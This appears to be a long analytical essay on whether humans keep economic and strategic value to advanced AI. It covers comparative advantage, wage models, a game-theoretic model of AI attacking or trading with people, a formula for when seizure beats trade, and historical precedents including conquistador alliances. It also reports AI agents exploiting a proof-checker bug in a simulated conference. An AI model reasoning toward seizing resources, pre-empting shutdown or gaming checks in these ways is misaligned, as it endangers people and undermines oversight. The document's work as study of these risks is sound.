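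Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points for the highest value. Each solver had its own three step lengths between 1 and 20, which makes 6,840 possible solvers. Ten random solvers together beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she chose groups for the greatest diversity by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She therefore credits the randomness, which a computer can produce without people. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* argues that diversity does play a role, because the best solvers tend to resemble one another and get stuck in the same places, while diverse solvers explore more of the terrain. This happens only when the problem is rugged enough and there are many possible approaches.

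For people to matter in Hong and Page's model, there must be some solution short of x* at which every available AI system is stuck and at least one person is not. The theorem cannot show that such a solution exists, because it assumes the pool contains whatever solvers the problem requires. The type of problem also matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research that found diversity counts for more than ability when people estimate a quantity, while the reverse tends to hold for difficult technical and mathematical problems. AI research involves many such technical and mathematical problems.

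More connection is not always better, either. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews research on groups of people, groups of AI agents and mixtures of the two. Densely connected groups do best on easy problems because good solutions spread quickly. On hard problems, sparser networks often do better because their members don't all settle on the same early answer. Size and diversity help up to a point, then hurt as coordination takes more effort and members find it harder to work together. Anderson's claim that every added connection can expand intelligence therefore needs to be qualified by the type of problem and how its solvers are connected.

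### What a weaker partner adds

Estimation is the favorable case for diversity, and it allows an exact answer to the question of when a better system should listen to a worse one. Suppose an AI system and a person estimate the same quantity, and neither is biased. The standard deviation of the AI's errors is a, that of the person's errors is h, and r is the correlation between the two. If the person's estimate gets the weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

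(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)rah.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the person:

w = (a² − rah) / (a² + h² − 2rah).

This is positive only if r is smaller than a/h. With a = 1, h = 2 and r = 0.2, the person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, but the person still gets a weight of about 14%, and the error variance falls by about 9%. If the person's errors are five times as large as the AI's and r is still 0.2, the best weight is zero. The table keeps the AI's error at 1 and compares r = 0.2 with r = 0, where the errors are unrelated.

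| Person's error h | Best weight on the person, r = 0.2 | Fall in error variance, r = 0.2 | Best weight and fall in error variance, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 9% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 10 | −1% | 1% | 1% |

The weight in the last row is negative because the person and the AI share part of their errors. When a very inaccurate person guesses far above the AI, this suggests that the AI has also guessed slightly too high, so the best combination is slightly below the AI's guess. The person's guess is still useful, but only as a sign of which way the AI is likely to be wrong.

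If AI improves while people stay as they are, a falls and h does not, which has the same effect as moving down the table. The benefit of asking people shrinks much faster than the gap grows. Independent errors keep the weight on people's answers above zero, but an AI that is ten times as accurate as a person gains only 1% from asking them. In the terms of the first section, T − S is then positive but so small that a small cost c of keeping people would outweigh it.

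People could try to keep up by using AI themselves, which reduces their errors but probably makes those errors more like the AI's. Hemmatian and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw one another's estimates became more alike, more confident and, as a group, less accurate. Suppose AI advice halves a person's errors from 3 to 1.5 but raises their correlation with the AI's from 0.2 to 0.7. The best weight on the person's estimate then drops from about 5% to below zero. People who want to contribute to such a system may do better to form an opinion before consulting it.

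### Variety from other machines

The AI system in this example could also ask another AI. If both make errors of size 1 and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their estimates gives an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.8, the variance falls by 10%. A second AI that mostly makes the same mistakes as the first would therefore help slightly more than the person, whose errors are twice as large and have a correlation of 0.2 with the first AI's.

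The system could consult both. Averaging more such AIs lowers the error variance towards ρ, here 0.8, but never below it. Adding the person to this unlimited pool would lower it further, to 0.76. But the person would now get no positive weight once h reached 4, rather than 5. If developers could make their AIs varied enough that ρ fell below 0.4, even the person with h = 2 would get no positive weight. In this model, people keep their value only as long as AI systems share mistakes that people don't make.

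A single model may contain some useful variety of its own. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Evans and Agüera y Arcas, examines reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. The team gave 8,262 problems to the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and to ordinary models related to them, and used another AI to look for signs of conversation in the written steps. After adjusting for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, questions followed by answers were about 35 percentage points more common in it than in its ordinary counterpart's, and shifts in perspective were about 21 points more common. In one chemistry problem, the AI judge identified five voices, including a skeptic who rechecked assumptions.

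To test whether such conversation helps, the researchers took a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8% on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Pushing the pattern in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also made the model check its results more often, and in the statistical analysis, checking and similar habits accounted for part of the gain. "Oh!" may therefore help partly by prompting the model to check its work, whether or not a debate takes place.

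In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model for correct answers and proper formatting, but not for conversation. Its accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself as it improved. They also prepared some models with examples of dialogue and others with correct solutions in a single voice. After 150 steps of training, one model prepared with dialogue reached 40% accuracy, compared with about 18% for the same model prepared with monologues.

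Evans and colleagues cite this study as showing that conversation causally accounts for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The experiments don't establish that much. Kim and colleagues intervened only in small models, on arithmetic puzzles and a test of spotting false political headlines. For the large models, they have only a statistical association. But even if the stronger claim is right and good reasoning is social, one machine can hold the whole conversation. The study is therefore evidence that debate is valuable, but also that the other voices need not be human.

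Genewein and colleagues describe automated corporations and markets in which separate AI systems divide up problems that none of them could solve alone. Human organizations need layers of managers because people communicate slowly, whereas an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly. AI collectives could also train a specialist on many lifetimes of recorded experience, run as many copies of it as they need, and stop them afterwards.

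The same report acknowledges that it is an open question whether near-identical models gain much from working in groups. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members with different specialties. Today's AI groups clearly benefit from working in parallel, but their specialization is often superficial because developers give different instructions to copies of the same generalist model. Their efficiency gains therefore often come from doing more at once. That can be enough to beat people at many tasks, but it does not reduce mistakes that all the copies share.

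Genewein and colleagues describe a case that shows both sides of this. In a simulated conference, AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread through the group. Some agents then became whistleblowers without being told to. They criticized the cheats, tried to alert the organizers and staged a boycott. So an AI group can produce its own dissenters, though these could not stop the cheating. Genewein and colleagues think the dissenters could have contained it if they had been able to punish the cheats or call in the experimenters.

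The most serious candidate for a mistake shared by all AI systems is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn concepts that people have already formed. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but only on science from before Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If models cannot form new basic concepts, every copy could get stuck at the same point, where a person might be able to move on. This would satisfy the condition that Hong and Page's theorem requires. The barrier remains a hypothesis, though, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems could get past it without people by forming concepts from raw sensor data and testing them in the physical world.

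### Local knowledge

The estimator example treats accuracy as an average over all questions, which hides the best argument on the human side. A shopkeeper may estimate almost everything less accurately than an AI and still know that the bridge into town washed out this morning, while a million copies of the AI will all be wrong about it in the same way.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made this point about central planners in 1945. He argued that much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that it never exists in one mind or in a form that a planner could collect. He therefore wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot and let prices coordinate them. As Farrell and colleagues summarize his idea, a price compresses a vast amount of detail into something that buyers and producers can use without understanding that detail. People also have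 tacit knowledge that they could not write down, such as a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong.

If Hayek's argument applies to AI, it supports giving people a little power as well as using what they know. A planner who could collect people's knowledge would need them only as informants, but where the knowledge stays with them, it makes sense to let them decide. The argument also implies that a great many people are useful, whereas in the estimator model a sample provides enough variety. If people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, averaging the estimates of 1,000 people gives an error variance only about 0.2% higher than averaging those of everyone alive. A system that used human opinions only to balance its own mistakes could therefore do without nearly all of humanity. To know about every bridge, however, it would need someone or something near each one.

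The central planner Hayek criticized was a small office with slow communications, while AI could run on cameras, phones and machines everywhere and share what it observes almost instantly. AI systems could also acquire local knowledge of their own, since a copy that has spent a year in one workshop knows things that other copies don't. They might even share this knowledge more easily than people do, because one copy can transfer its memory to another without putting it into words. Sensors don't yet cover everything, and people will probably know many things first for as long as they do much of the work. But that advantage depends on people being there and doing the work, so it shrinks as machines replace them.

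Knowledge of what people want is harder to replace, because people change their minds and often discover their preferences only when they face a choice. Even an AI that observed people perfectly might have to keep asking them what they want, if it aimed to serve them or still had to trade with them or persuade them.

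## Economic and game-theoretic models of trade between humans and AI

A system that does everything better than people can still gain by trading with them because of comparative advantage, the ability to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than a trading partner. Opportunity cost is what a producer gives up by making one thing instead of another. Economists have long used comparative advantage to explain trade between rich and poor countries, and some now use it to argue that people could stay valuable however capable AI becomes.

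### Designs and repairs

Suppose an AI system can make 100 designs or 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can make 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI is 100 times as fast at designs and 25 times as fast at repairs. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the AI could make two designs and the person only half a design. If they trade one for one, the person spends the hour on two repairs and receives two designs, twice as many as they could have made. The AI gets two repairs for two designs, when doing the repairs itself would take as long as making four designs. Both gain at any exchange rate between half a design and two designs per repair.

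The AI gains only two designs from each hour of human work, when it can make 100 in the same time. If it becomes ten times as fast at both tasks, it still gains two designs, now out of 1,000. If it improves only at designs, and can make 1,000 designs or 50 repairs an hour, it gives up 20 designs for each repair it makes and gains 38 designs from an hour of human work. But if it improves only at repairs and reaches 200 an hour, both sides give up half a design for each repair and neither gains from trade. The gains depend on how the AI's abilities at different tasks compare, so greater ability can raise them, lower them or leave them unchanged.

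### Upkeep and property

The example so far leaves out the resources needed to keep the person alive. Suppose the land and energy that support the person for an hour could instead run AI that makes five repairs. The AI gains two designs from trade, which are worth one repair to it. Whoever controls the land and energy gets five repairs by using them for AI, but only the equivalent of one by leaving them to the person. Even if the person worked unpaid, the controller would get only two repairs.

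This is consistent with the theory of comparative advantage, which compares trade with each side working alone and assumes that each side keeps what it owns. The theory doesn't compare trade with robbery, so an AI system can gain from trading with people and still gain more from taking their land.

If property is secure, a person who owns land is safe. They could live on it, or rent some of it to the AI for up to five repairs an hour, which is more than they can earn by working. A tenant could starve even if nobody stole anything or broke a contract, because land that yields five repairs an hour to an AI will rent for about that much, and the tenant produces only two. People who hope to live by trade with AI therefore need secure property, and they also need to own enough of it or earn more than their upkeep costs.

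### Scarce chips or scarce energy

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) argues that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at every one of them. In his example, AI can use a given amount of computing power to produce $1,000 of value in a doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The AI is the better doctor, but it produces $1,000 more in engineering, so Smith concludes that the human should see the patient.

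Smith's argument works only if AI is limited by a shortage that doesn't limit people. A shortage of computing power fits, because human brains and muscles use none. Readers objected that computing power would become extremely cheap. Smith replied that more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI, so the best uses of AI keep rising in value. That is a good reason to think AI's time will always have a price, but the price need not be high. If there were enough chips for all the engineering anybody wanted, the spare chips would go to medicine. A human doctor could then charge no more than it cost to run an AI for an equally good appointment.

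*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, objects more broadly that his model relies on simplifying assumptions that do not hold for strong AI. Smith himself accepts one such problem, which is that people and AI both need energy. If chipmakers could turn energy into computing power without other bottlenecks, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until most people could not afford food. He notes that horses' comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them. But he doubts that energy will be the only limit on computing power, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little.

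Smith also expects governments to protect people's share of energy. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for laws that limit how much land and energy data centers can take. Comparative advantage would then determine only what work people did. Their safety would come from their power to make laws, which would protect them only while AI still needed human permission.

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, argues that comparative advantage guarantees nobody a living wage. It ensures that people can find something to specialize in, but the pay could be too low to buy food. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

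Y = AL^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

Here L is labor, K is capital such as machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to AL^(a−1)K^b. AI that can do every job counts as labor. Suppose a + b = 0.9, and AI multiplies both labor and capital by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same. Without better technology, output rises about 500-fold but the wage falls by half. Keeping the wage unchanged would require A to double.

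Barnett thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years, but he doesn't think that innovation can continue forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, additional AI pushes wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation eventually stopped such a fall by reducing the number of workers, which raised wages. AI removes this lower limit on wages if it can work on less energy than a human body needs.

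He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his guesses. The formula shows only that the result depends on whether technology improves faster than land and other fixed resources become scarce.

Smith and Barnett therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think that competition for land and energy could push wages below the price of food, and they differ mainly over how likely this is and whether wages can stay high for long. Low wages would not necessarily make people poor. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but most people much richer, because people also have income from investments. These investors would be in the same position as the landowner in the example. But people without property would need support from others, and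 property owners would need AI systems, or whoever controls them, to respect their ownership.

### Wages as computing power grows

In the theoretical study *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo examines what happens when computers can do all economically valuable work and their number keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from supplementary work (called "accessory work" in the July 2025 draft), which can stay at the same level without holding the economy back. Producing energy is plausibly bottleneck work, and live theater might be supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

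Output then becomes a simple sum:

Y = A(Q + H).

Q is the amount of computing power, A is its productivity, and H is the human workforce, measured by the computing power that could replace it. If replacing an accountant takes one unit of computing power, the accountant earns what that unit earns. People whose work nobody has automated earn less than an AI replacement would cost, because otherwise someone would have automated it. Their jobs can be stable, but their wages do not keep growing with the economy. Even so, the average wage stays higher than it was before this kind of AI existed.

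Labor's share of income is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. The table sets both H and A at 1.

| Computing power Q | Total output | Total wages | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

In the bottom row, output would fall by only a thousandth if every worker vanished. In the terms of the first section, T − S stays at 1 while T grows to 1,000. People would still earn as much as before, but they could no longer win concessions by threatening to stop work.

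Workers do better in Restrepo's model than in Barnett's because Restrepo's leaves out land. In his model, new computers add to what people produce without taking anything that people need. If AI and people must share a fixed supply of land or energy, wages can fall. Wages therefore depend on physical resources as well as on what AI can do.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI can't do even a few essential tasks, people's work can become extremely valuable. In the 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues, people's share of income equals the share of tasks they do. If AI does 99% of tasks and its work increases by a factor of a million, the model's Cobb-Douglas formula implies that output rises by a factor of 1,000,000^0.99, or about 870,000. People still receive 1% of output, so their wages rise by the same factor. An AI system that relied on such an economy would lose almost everything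 if people stopped working.

But this can end abruptly. Smith describes *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, a paper in which the economists Korinek and Suh model AI leaving fewer and fewer tasks to people. Wages can rise without limit as long as there are some tasks only people can do. When machines take over the last one, wages drop sharply, though not to zero, because people are no longer an essential complement to machines but a poor substitute for them.

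Suppose a product worth $100 needs an hour of human work and an hour of AI work, and the AI work costs almost nothing. If human workers are scarce, buyers might pay them nearly $100 for that hour. Once a machine can do the human part for $1, nobody will pay a person more than $1 for it. The high wage is also a strong reason to build that machine. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that people will stay valuable, since wages could be at their highest just before the last task is automated.

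### Earth's sunlight

These models mostly concern economies in which people own the AI or at least keep their property. In his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a superintelligence that nobody controls. He is replying to people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

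If a superintelligent system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce the energy it collected by only about 4.5 ten-billionths, the fraction of the sky that Earth takes up as seen from the Sun. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but would refuse to give.

Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, or more than 20 megawatts for each person alive. To buy that share from an AI, the average person would have to offer something worth more to it than the computing those 20 megawatts could power, and the AI would have to be unable to get it for less elsewhere. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee either condition. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, so an AI that wanted a few thousand human workers could keep them in heated greenhouses using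 a tiny fraction of Earth's sunlight.

The comparison with Arnault is a weaker argument against the hope that a superintelligence might be generous. Arnault would need more than $600 billion to give everyone in the world $77, while the system would have to spare only one Earth. A very slight concern for people might lead it to give up 4.5 ten-billionths of its income. But people would then survive because of the system's goals, whether or not they had anything to sell.

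### Ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing people want, and that people could take anything they did want. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts thinks this is broadly wrong. In her view, ants could do many tasks better than people, and people would pay them well, but nobody can explain this to an ant. AI systems and people can talk to each other, so they would not face the main obstacle to trade with ants.

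Grace's argument makes trade between AI and people more plausible as long as people can do some things better. It gives less support for trade with a system that surpasses them at everything. Even with good communication, trade is only one possible arrangement. A shepherd can tell a dog what to do, but the dog gets food and affection rather than a share of the profits. It cannot choose another employer or legally claim wages, and breeders change dogs to suit their owners.

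### A game of attack and trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make trade with AI safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they model a game between people and misaligned AI of moderate power, which has some chance of escaping human control but would run a serious risk in an open fight. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes switching the AI off or retraining it so that it no longer pursues its goals. For the AI, it means permanently preventing people from pursuing theirs. In the table, each cell gives the payoff to people first and to the AI second.

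| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People ignore AI | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. The AI faces the same choice, so attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice. Yet both would get three times as much if they left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

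The payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's model are invented numbers, and only their order matters. They derive that order partly from existing law, which treats AI systems as property. A company may therefore delete a system whose goals only partly match its own, and the authorities would help if the system resisted. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first. Neither side gains much from a limited attack, because the other could recover and retaliate.

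A contract not to attack each other would not help, since nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. A legal right not to be shut down is also hard to make credible. It benefits AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect people to withdraw the right once doing so became worthwhile. People who expected AI to grow stronger might attack while they still could. Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted.

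Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might sell people a vaccine formula in exchange for computing power. A court could enforce such a contract because the stakes are small, and both sides could make another one the next day. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains a payoff of 3 from each exchange. After 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking a peaceful opponent, so peace also becomes an equilibrium.

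They leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But with enough discounting, no number of exchanges would suffice. If each exchange counts for a fraction x less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/x, which exceeds 5,000 only if x is below 0.06%. A similar risk in each round that the other side ends the relationship would have the same effect. The exact threshold depends on invented payoffs, but whenever one exchange is worth very little compared with a successful attack, both sides must be very patient and trust each other to remain so.

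Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium after people give AI these rights, because an AI that is sure people will attack does better by attacking. The more the AI gains from peaceful trade, the more risk of a human attack it should accept. If peaceful trade is worth 5,100 to the AI, it should attack if it thinks the chance of a human attack is above 9%, but if peaceful trade is worth 10,000, it should keep trading unless that chance exceeds 83%. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, before AI becomes dangerous, so that people can show that they mean to cooperate.

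A deeper problem is that this model treats the gain from an attack as a single fixed prize, while trade brings in income every year. An AI system that seized the world's power stations and factories could keep using them too, so it would compare its yearly income with people to its yearly income without them. A patient system would choose whichever is larger, so a long future makes peace attractive only if people add more to its income than they cost to keep.

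### When the gains run out

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing left to offer, but they think this could take a very long time to happen. Their example is a misaligned AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computing power, it may give people vaccine formulas in exchange for maintaining its servers, because controlling robots would take computing power that it could use to find primes. But if it is short of energy, it has a reason to take over the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

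They suggest that more powerful AI might solve its energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion reactors, and that only an extremely powerful system would have no reason to trade. But in the example of designs and repairs, an AI that is nowhere near omnipotent could have a reason to take a person's resources. It would have one if it could produce 5 repairs with the resources that sustain a person who produces 2, and could take those resources with little effort.

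War usually destroys resources, though. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side expects to end up with 40% of the original resources, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. By the same arithmetic, if the AI has a 95% chance of winning, it expects 76% from war and people expect 4%. Both would still prefer a peaceful division, but people might have to accept barely more than 4%, which could leave them poor and without influence.

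Gains from trade also change the earlier condition for when a system would attempt a takeover. Suppose trade with people is worth g a year to an AI system, and their land and energy would be worth u a year if it took them. An attempt costs K and succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing. If d is the yearly rate at which it discounts the future, trade is worth g/d in total and an attempt is worth pu/d − K. Trade is therefore better when

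g + dK > pu.

With g = 1 and u = 5, as in the repairs example, a system that could attack at no cost should keep trading if its chance of success is below 20%. If success is certain and d is 5%, it should keep trading only if an attack costs more than 80 times its yearly gain from trade. Scarce computing power raises g when people can do work that would otherwise need chips. Abundant energy lowers u. People could raise K by arranging for resources that the AI wants to be destroyed if it attacks, a possibility Salib and Goldstein mention.

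Economic and game-theoretic models can show under what conditions trade beats seizure, but the values of g, u, K and p have to come from elsewhere. The models cannot be used to determine whether chips will stay scarcer than energy, how long some tasks will need a person, or whether courts could enforce a judgment against an AI system stronger than the police.

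## Precedents from biology and history

Neither side can use models to settle how a stronger party will treat a weaker one, so both also argue from precedent. People who expect a takeover tend to cite horses and the Spanish conquistadors, while people who expect integration tend to cite evolution. Either side could cite the Neanderthals, who died out but left some of their DNA in living people.

### Neanderthals

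In his Edge essay, Anderson says that modern humans "presumably" suppressed the Neanderthals by violence. His caution is justified, because Neanderthal DNA does not show why they disappeared. They died out about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping and interbreeding with modern humans for several thousand years. According to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*, people outside sub-Saharan Africa now carry about 2% Neanderthal ancestry on average, with individuals ranging from 1 to 4%. *Our Tangled Family Tree*, a 2021 review, reports that the share is 8 to 20% higher in East Asians than in Europeans, a difference of only a few tenths of a percentage point.

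Before 2010, genetic studies mostly supported the view that modern humans from Africa had replaced older populations outright. In 2010, researchers published DNA from three Neanderthal bones found in Croatia, and the accepted account became what *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* calls "leaky replacement".

Natural selection quickly removed part of the Neanderthal DNA that modern humans inherited, and most of the rest seems to have lasted because it neither helped nor harmed them. This gives little support to the view, which someone on Anderson's side might take, that the surviving DNA was a contribution modern humans valued enough to keep. Interbreeding also doesn't seem to have absorbed the last Neanderthals of northwestern Europe. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) examines ten who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when modern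 humans had already reached Europe. Recent modern human ancestors would have left long stretches of DNA in their genomes, and the researchers found none.

AI systems cannot interbreed with people, and the nearest equivalent is their training on human text. A language model owes people a far larger share of its knowledge than the roughly 2% of DNA that many people today inherited from Neanderthals. But the comparison is not reassuring, because Neanderthals died out even though some of their DNA survived, and human knowledge could likewise survive in AI systems after people were gone.

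### Mitochondria and the major transitions

Evans and colleagues expect AI to be "deeply entangled with its forebears" if it follows the path of earlier major evolutionary transitions. The concept of major transitions comes from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who in 1995 listed the great changes in how living things are organized. Genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into bodies, and solitary insects into colonies. In many of these transitions, units that had reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as part of the larger whole.

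Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. Nearly all animals, plants and fungi depend on this partnership, but the former bacteria lost most of their genes, some of which moved into the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria keep 37 genes, and *The Nobel prize in physiology and medicine* puts their DNA at 0.0005% of the complete genome. They cannot live outside the cell, which makes nearly all their proteins and breaks down defective mitochondria.

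Mitochondria are the best precedent for the claim that a larger system can need its smaller parts more or less forever, but they give little reason to hope that the parts will have any say in what the system does. People in their position would be indispensable but powerless. Even mitochondria can sometimes be replaced. A gut microbe called *Monocercomonoides* has lost them completely, apparently after its ancestors acquired bacterial genes that did the mitochondria's one essential job in another way.

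The comparison fails mainly because AI systems and people reproduce separately, while a cell and its mitochondria multiply together. Whatever harms the cell or its mitochondria usually harms the descendants of both, and evolution has had a very long time to align their interests. A developer, however, can make a million copies of a model without any increase in the number of people. Engineers can also set out to design a replacement for a part they depend on, which evolution cannot do.

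Evans and colleagues might answer that mitochondria are the wrong comparison. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions also includes the step from primate groups to human societies with language, and people in those societies still have their own children and can sometimes leave. If AI joins people together as language did, they might lose much less independence than the bacteria that became mitochondria did. But the list does not show which transition AI would resemble.

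### Horses

In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used the decline of the horse to illustrate what technology might do to workers. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) calls this comparison one of the most common replies to his claim that human-level AI would not make labor worthless. The historian Matthew Lowenstein applies it to superintelligence in a working paper for the Hoover Institution.

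For a long time, predictions of the end of the horse were wrong. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how a horse towing a canal boat could pull 50 times as much as it could on a road. Some observers therefore expected transport to need far fewer horses, but trade grew and the drop didn't come. Railways did put long-distance coaches out of business, and between Liverpool and Manchester the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

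The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do almost everything a horse did. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920, close to their peak, and about 246,000 tractors. By 1954 they had about 4.1 million horses and mules and 4.7 million tractors, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports from US Department of Agriculture figures. By 1970 there were about 3 million horses and mules, according to Lowenstein's data. Early tractors were clumsy, and even in 1940 most farms had horses or mules but no tractor. The number of animals fell by 44% in the two decades to 1940, and by another 46% over the next decade.

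Horses were also expensive to keep. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that the land feeding American horses and mules peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. Between 1880 and 1920, these animals consumed the output of more than a quarter of harvested cropland. Like the person in the designs-and-repairs example, a horse could still do useful work after the tractor arrived, but the work was worth less than the animal's upkeep. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that this was not enough because shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time did not also become cheaper.

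The number of horses and mules on farms fell without a campaign against them, presumably mostly because owners did not breed replacements. Of the 314,000 that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 19,000, or 6%, though the share rose later in the decade. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a machine, partly out of attachment.

People's attachment to horses has also kept the species going. The United States now has about 6.7 million horses, according to EquiManagement's *Business Briefs*, though this figure isn't strictly comparable with the older counts of farm horses and mules. Most of the jobs horses still do, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse. Lowenstein argues that people like horses but never liked them enough to give up so much land permanently. An AI system with a mild fondness for people might make a similar choice,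 and the number of people it kept would depend on its tastes.

Unlike horses, people can own property, vote and anticipate the machines that might replace them. Leontief's warning has also not come true so far, since American unemployment has generally stayed well below its 1982 peak. This is evidence against the view that every new machine makes workers redundant. It is weaker evidence about a machine that can do nearly every job, because there was also a century of false alarms about machines replacing horses before one could do nearly all their work.

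### The Spanish conquest of Mexico

In a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro set out against the Incas with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three had better equipment than most of their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. Kokotajlo, who notes that he is not a historian, thinks they succeeded because of skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had gained from earlier expeditions.

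In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle.

Historians put even more weight on the allies. In *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, Matthew Restall (2021) points out that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Most of the rest were Nahuas, a large group of peoples that included the Aztecs, and many were subjects of the empire. When the defenders captured 68 Spaniards in one battle in June 1521, tens of thousands of these allies went home. They came back in July, and the city fell in August. Learn's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* reports the archaeologist David Carballo's view that the Spaniards needed the cooperation of Texcoco, on the lakeshore, to bring ships and siege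 weapons against the island city.

Cortés had been even weaker the year before. He lost two thirds of his men when he fled the capital in June 1520, according to the American Historical Association, and retreated to the independent state of Tlaxcala. Some Tlaxcalan leaders opposed the alliance, and they could probably have destroyed what was left of his force.

So the force that defeated the Aztecs was not small, which makes the conquest weaker evidence that a tiny group with a modest advantage can defeat an empire. But the role of local allies supports Karnofsky's expectation that AI systems would work through human allies, and it suggests how such allies might reason. Carballo thinks the Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as one more power that could help them against an old enemy. Empires in the region usually taxed the peoples they defeated and otherwise left them alone, so the Tlaxcalans had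 little reason to expect rulers who would replace their religion and settle their land.

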